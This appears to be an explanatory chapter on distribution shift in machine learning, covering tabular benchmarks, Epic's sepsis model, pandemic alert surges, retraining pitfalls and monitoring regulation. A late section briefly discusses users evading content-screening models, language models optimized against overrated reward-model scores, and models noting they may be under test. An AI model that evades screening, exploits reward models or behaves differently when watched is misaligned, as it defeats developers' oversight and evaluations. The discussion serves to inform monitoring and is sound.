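Gardner and colleagues also found that source accuracy and the change in class proportions together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if a model predicts that everyone is healthy and the disease rate rises by 10 percentage points, its accuracy falls by exactly 10 points. Models for rare outcomes often behave similarly. The result does not mean that most of the shifts were label shifts in the strict sense, because Gardner and colleagues counted any change in P(y),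 and both the spread of the infection and the preventive treatment would qualify.

The methods tested in the study for coping with label shift did not remove the relation. But the study assumed that developers have no target data, not even unlabelled inputs, so these methods couldn't estimate the new class proportions. Their failure is not evidence against black-box shift estimation or the EM method, which do estimate those proportions.

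TableShift also selects for failures, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap between source and target accuracy. On these tasks, a well-tuned tree model lost between 1.25 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly. The loss on the income task is much smaller than the 10.3-point loss between California and Puerto Rico. One likely reason is that the TableShift model was trained on several regions instead of a single state.

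### Why images and tables may differ

Liu and colleagues suggest that images contain more of the information that determines the label than tables do. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the picture contains whatever the label depends on. Unless the labelling is very noisy, the same picture should get the same label everywhere. A row in a census table doesn't contain everything that determines a person's income, and what it leaves out may vary from place to place.

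Liu and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and WhyShift contains no images that could test it. Cai and colleagues analysed one dataset of satellite images, and their result is consistent with the conjecture. With ordinary training, the change in P(y|x) explained none of the loss of about 7 points.

The argument also depends on where the labels come from. If a radiologist labels a scan by looking for a visible fracture, the scan is like the photograph. If the label is whether the patient was still alive a year later, the scan is more like the census row, because treatment, age and many other factors affect survival but aren't visible in the scan.

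Liu and colleagues group text with images because the words usually contain most of the information needed for a prediction. This is reasonable for judging whether a film review is favourable, but less so for a question about who holds a political office, where the right answer changes over time and the text doesn't include the date. WhyShift and TableShift contain only tables, so neither shows how common each type of shift is in text.

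*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a controlled experiment on images to show how much the type of shift can matter. The researchers trained three generative models, one each on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Each model can produce new images and calculate the exact probability of any image. The researchers could therefore use Bayes' theorem to work out the true P(y|x) for every generated picture, which nobody can do for real photographs.

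They then made the classes unequal, going from equal shares to as much as 70%, 20% and 10%, and separately added noise to the images. They measured the size of each change by its KL divergence from the original distribution. Unequal classes barely affected accuracy at divergences where noise made it collapse.

The result for unequal classes is almost inevitable with images this clear. The best possible classifier would misclassify only 0.23% of them, and the networks the researchers trained to check their images reached 97% to 98% accuracy. If a classifier is about that accurate on every class, new class proportions can't change its accuracy much, just as they didn't change the error of the protein test in the screening programme. Regret must also be small, because it can't exceed the classifier's error.

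The protein test was wrong about one person in ten, which made a regret of 8 points possible. Label shift is therefore much less of a problem when the input almost determines the outcome, which is more often true of photographs than of table rows.

The noise is harder to classify because it fits both the Y→X definition of concept shift and Storkey's domain shift. Many of the noisy images probably also lie outside the source's support. The experiment did not test the case where people start giving the same picture a different label, so it does not show how harmful that would be. Khorasani and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusions are useful only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones.

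### Which models cope better

If most large performance losses on tabular data come from changes in P(y|x), methods designed for other kinds of shift should give disappointing results there, and Liu and colleagues found roughly this. The ranking of the 22 methods changed from one source-target pair to the next, even when the source was the same. Methods for imbalanced classes and for fairness did about as well as plain XGBoost. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) did well on three of the seven examples and badly on the others.

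Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) performed noticeably better when the researchers used target labels to choose its settings. In a separate analysis of 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong reports that the choice between trees, neural networks and linear models mattered more than the set of distributions DRO guarded against. The worst case that DRO optimized for also didn't resemble the real target states.

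Distribution shift remains a problem for newer models. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with three tree-based methods and three neural networks on distribution shifts from WhyShift and TableShift. They recommend TabPFN v2 for small datasets, for covariate shift and for tasks with balanced classes. However, its performance fell substantially under concept shift, and they conclude that tree-based models are still the best general choice when conditions may change.

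If the labelled rows in TabPFN's context come from the source, TabPFN can't learn the new relation from them, so its weakness under concept shift is expected. Trees trained on the same rows can't learn it either. In WhyShift, tree-based methods were among the most accurate on the target in six of the seven examples, but they lost about as much accuracy as the other methods. Their advantage on the target probably comes from fitting the source better.

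## Failures and safeguards in deployed systems

When a deployed model fails, its operators rarely run the tests that could identify the type of shift. Outsiders then have to infer it from what changed, when it changed and which measure of performance got worse. The strength of this evidence varies widely, even between failures of the same model.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had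 reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight alerted patients had the condition.

Pure label shift can't explain the lower AUROC. AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so it stays the same if sepsis merely becomes more or less common.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* suggests that a difference in labels may explain the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of two federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.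 If the difference in definitions is the main reason for the gap in accuracy, this is concept shift caused by a change in what counts as the outcome, and it was present from the first day of use.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of sepsis can matter. It tested the second version of Epic's model against each of three definitions, using 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts.

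| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients, inputs and model were the same in every row, so the labels alone account for the difference of 0.09. The gap at Michigan was 0.13 to 0.20. We can't subtract one from the other, because the model version and definitions differed, but a large part of the Michigan gap could plausibly have come from the labels.

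The timing of the scores may explain some of the rest. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. There was no similar drop when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

Differences between patients may also matter, though the evidence is weaker. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied the model's first version in two county emergency departments in Houston. It caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. They think their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from the people in Epic's training data, and that this probably affected the results. But they did not test this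 explanation, and their definition of sepsis also differed from Epic's.

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the sepsis model's first version have found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Patients, definitions and timing rules varied between these studies, so nobody can attribute the range to a single type of shift.

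Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four systems had fine-tuned the new version, so the study can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the new design.

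Large differences between hospitals remained even after fine-tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model did best where more cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers suggest that infections contracted outside the hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a stay.

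### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The University of Michigan switched off the first version's alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts also surged elsewhere. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

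Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't fully explain the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition had changed.

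An unaltered model can raise more alerts only if its inputs change, so P(x) must have changed. Whether P(y|x) also changed is less clear. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) states that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept shift, and it is plausible because COVID-19 causes fever without a bacterial infection. But the study of the 24 hospitals did not measure the model's accuracy, so the alerts could have been correct warnings about very ill people.

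Recording COVID-19 test results would not have fixed the old model, because its training data contained no patients with the disease. The hospital also had no time to collect new labels. Pausing the alerts was reasonable even though nobody had identified the type of shift.

### Changes in coding, software and treatment

Finlayson and colleagues list many other causes of dataset shift in medicine, with evidence for each, in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. Some are much easier to diagnose than the problem with the sepsis alerts.

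In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, one in six diagnostic categories became at least 20% more or less common as soon as ICD-10 diagnosis codes replaced ICD-9. People's health can't have changed that quickly, so the cause was almost certainly the new coding. This is what Storkey calls domain shift for a model that uses the codes as inputs, but it is concept shift for a model that predicts them.

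The cause is just as well established for a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. After researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, the model worked with both systems, which is good evidence that the difference in recording caused the problem.

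After the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, hospitals almost immediately recorded 2.8 times as many cases of severe sepsis. Reported mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell, most likely because hospitals had begun to record milder cases as sepsis. If so, P(x|y) changed along with the share of positive cases. Such a change is easily mistaken for label shift, in which the share changes but patients with the diagnosis still resemble those from before.

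The usual corrections for label shift would fail here. If the patients coming into the hospital had not changed, a fixed model would make the same predictions as before, and the confusion-matrix method would estimate no increase in the rate of sepsis. The developer would have to find out about the new codes from the people who use them.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a real-world counterpart to the preventive treatment in the infection example. A model of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated as the disease grew less common, and the researchers who studied it thought the growing use of statins best explained this. This is probably concept shift, but it is less certain than the coding cases because the change was gradual and other habits changed over the same years.

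A change that should matter doesn't always show up in the data. Finlayson and colleagues warn about newer, more sensitive tests for troponin, a protein the heart releases when damaged. A positive result used to mean a heart attack almost every time, but the newer tests are positive in many other conditions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) looked for this problem at two hospitals that had upgraded their troponin tests and found no data shift, though it did find shifts at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed. Because monitoring inputs doesn't reveal a change in what a positive troponin result means, its detector could have missed one.

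The number and timing of tests matter because they reflect what doctors suspect. The supplement cites a study in which the time of the order was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. If a hospital starts ordering a test for everyone, the order no longer indicates that a doctor is worried, and a model that relies on it may overestimate the risk.

### A forecasting failure

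Google Flu Trends estimated the number of flu cases in the United States from online searches. It missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern, and markedly overestimated flu in later years. The supplement attributes both problems to a model that relied too much on simple seasonal trends and too little on other public data.

The 2009 failure fits concept shift caused by a proxy. Searches that rise every winter predict flu well as long as flu also rises every winter. When an outbreak comes at another time of year, the same search volume corresponds to far more flu. The later overestimates are harder to classify. People may have changed what they searched for, or the original model may have been poor, in which case there need not have been any shift.

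For the Brazilian credit records described earlier, by contrast, Maia Polo and colleagues had labels from both periods and could show that P(y|x) had changed. However, they were studying historical records, not the failure of a lender's model.

### Language models after their training cut-off

A language model's training data end at a certain date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. In that time, the correct answer to a question such as who leads a particular country may change while the question stays the same. This is concept shift for a model whose only input is the question. Adding today's date to the prompt may help the model detect that its information is old. It doesn't solve the problem, because no training example comes from after the cut-off.

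Giving the model a search tool works better because the documents it finds contain the missing information. In the terms used earlier, the developer has recorded the omitted variable. The right answer's relation to a current document is much more stable than its relation to the question alone. The model can still answer incorrectly if the search returns an outdated page.

Test questions written before the cut-off can't reveal this kind of error, because their answers are as old as the model's training data. A developer needs questions with recently checked answers.

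Many developers also use a second model to screen requests for harmful content. Its training data contain the kinds of misuse that people had already tried. Users who want to get past the model will look for wording that is missing from these data, so their requests tend to lie outside the support of the training distribution. The developer may also change its policy on what is allowed, which makes some of the old labels wrong. Relabelling old requests can fix the outdated labels, but handling new wording requires new examples.

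Reward models have a related problem. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how good an answer is, and developers then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. The rated answers usually came from an earlier version of the language model, and the new answers become less like them as training goes on.

This shift is worse than an accidental one because training reinforces the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. A test on ordinary answers would still show the reward model to be 99.9% reliable. But if the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the 1,000 include at least one of these overrated answers. To find the problem, people have to rate the answers that the reward model now scores highest.

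Safety tests have another weakness if a model can distinguish them from real use. During such tests, some recent models have produced text saying that they might be being tested. This doesn't prove that they behaved differently as a result. But if test cases are recognisably different from real ones, good results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave on the target distribution, however many tests the developer runs.

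### Choosing a response

These cases call for different responses, and some would do harm if used in the wrong case. The table combines the remedies recommended by Cai et al., Kellis, and Finlayson et al. with the results on correction and diagnosis from earlier sections.

| What changed | What to monitor | Are unlabelled data enough? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar inputs (covariate shift) | Inputs, and accuracy in each subgroup | Yes, if P(y\|x) is stable | Reweight, or leave a well-fitting flexible model alone |
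| New kinds of input | Share of inputs unlike the training data | Enough to find them, but not to learn their outcomes | Pass these cases to a person and label some of them |
| Class proportions (label shift) | Share of each predicted class | Yes, if P(x\|y) is stable | Correct the probabilities and reset the threshold |
| Relation between inputs and outcome (concept shift) | Accuracy on a random labelled sample | No | Collect new labels and adapt the model, or withdraw it |
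| An unrecorded variable | Accuracy by place and period | No | Record the variable and retrain |
| Measurement or coding of inputs | Changes of device, software or codes | Often, if the same cases exist in both forms | Convert the inputs, or retrain if that is impossible |
| Definition of the outcome | New guidelines, policies and payment rules | No, but old records may be enough | Relabel old records and retrain |
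| Outcomes that the model influences | What people do after each prediction | No | Record those actions and keep a comparison group |

Half of the rows require new outcome labels, so the most useful safeguard is probably to label a small random sample of cases regularly. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and its operator labels 100 random cases a month. If the operator investigates whenever there are 16 or more errors, a false alarm will occur about once every two years. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the check has an 87% chance of detecting the change in the first month. The operator could detect smaller changes by combining several months of results.

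Methods that use only unlabelled data save labelling work but are often disappointing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* used intensive care records to study a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. In every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms than in its original period. The researchers then trained a model on data from 2008 to 2016 and adapted it with 1,500 unlabelled recent patients. It missed about as many cases as a model trained in the ordinary way on data from the same years.

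Before any monitoring begins, engineers of safety-critical systems define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim a system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car designed for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car may still fail to recognise the sign because the training images included so few examples. A detector might flag both signs as unfamiliar. The developer has to collect more images of the European sign, but can deal with the Chinese one by keeping the car out of China.

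Whether to withdraw a model depends on what people would do without it. In the preventive treatment example, calling everybody healthy has a lower error than the old rule's 20.2%, so the operator should stop using the rule at once. If the best alternative had an error of 30%, it would make sense to keep the rule while collecting new labels. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess alerts and disable them quickly. That requires somebody with the authority to do it and a procedure for working without the model.

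### Retraining on late and altered outcomes

Retraining on recent data is the standard response to concept shift, but recent labels can be incomplete. Suppose 10% of a lender's customers default within a year, with the defaults spread evenly over the twelve months. The lender retrains its model on all the loans it made in the past year and counts every loan that has not yet defaulted as repaid. These loans are six months old on average, so only half of the eventual defaults have happened, and the new model learns a default rate of 5%.

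The lender can avoid this by using only loans that are at least a year old. The model will then always be a year behind, which is a serious weakness if the economy suddenly gets worse. Survival analysis accounts for how long the lender has observed each loan, so it can use the newer loans too. It still can't show what will happen in the later months of loans made under new conditions.

A second problem arises when people act on the predictions, a case of the performative prediction described earlier. Suppose that 40% of patients with certain symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that a model raises an alert whenever the risk is above 30%. Doctors respond with antibiotics, and only 20% of these patients develop sepsis. A model retrained on these outcomes estimates their risk at 20% and stops raising alerts. Without the alerts, doctors treat such patients later, and the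 rate returns to 40%.

Monitoring before the retraining would also be misleading. The model's risk estimates would be right for untreated patients, but the alerts would prevent half of the sepsis cases. Only one alert in five would then be followed by sepsis, so the model would appear to overestimate the risk.

The bias can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these orders can help create its own positive label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerted patients would have met the definition without the alerts, and the alerts lead doctors to order both for another 100 patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The share of alerts that appear correct rises from 20% to 30%, although the model has not improved.

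Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for the second version of Epic's model. They think the effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals introduced the new version. But the old version had already been sending alerts at all four health systems, so this comparison can't rule out an effect common to both versions.

Running a model silently prevents its alerts from changing the outcomes. Dutta and colleagues did this by storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Silent testing is harder once people depend on a model. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered silent testing of both versions ideal but not feasible, because the hospitals were using the alerts to care for patients.

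An operator with a live model can record what people did after each prediction and estimate what would have happened otherwise. This works only if similar cases were sometimes treated differently for reasons that the records capture. A lender can get this information more directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If 20 such applicants each had a 40% risk of default, about eight would default. The lender would bear those losses, but it would get labels for a group it otherwise learns nothing about.

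Retraining can improve a model's average performance while making it worse for some people. When Singh and colleagues retrained the Nebraska insurance model on everyone in the Louisiana data, its overall AUROC improved. But in the subgroup that the retraining had harmed most, its AUROC was only 0.418, compared with 0.664 for their targeted update. The confidence intervals for these two figures are very wide and overlap, so the exact difference means little, but the result is still a good reason to compare the old and new models in each important subgroup before switching.

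### Rules on monitoring after release

Regulators of medical devices traditionally assess a finished product, which doesn't suit a model that may need retraining. US law therefore allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

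A plan of this kind suits updates the manufacturer can foresee, such as recalibrating a model for each new hospital. It would have been much less useful in April 2020, because a manufacturer can't specify in advance how it will adapt a model to an unknown disease.

The plan governs changes to the model but does not by itself ensure that anyone notices when a change is needed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and recommends statistical tests that need few labels. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect drift, but the request did not create any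 new duties.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after release. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes this as an advantage, because choosing a good shift detector requires technical knowledge of the product that an outside auditor may lack. Some detectors were effective in the paper's simulations with retinal photographs, and it recommends testing them next on shifts that a deployed system has encountered.

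The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Organisations that use the system must monitor its operation and inform the provider if they find a risk. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule applies less clearly to batch models, which learn only when they are retrained, but retraining them on outcomes they influenced can cause the same problem.

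These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
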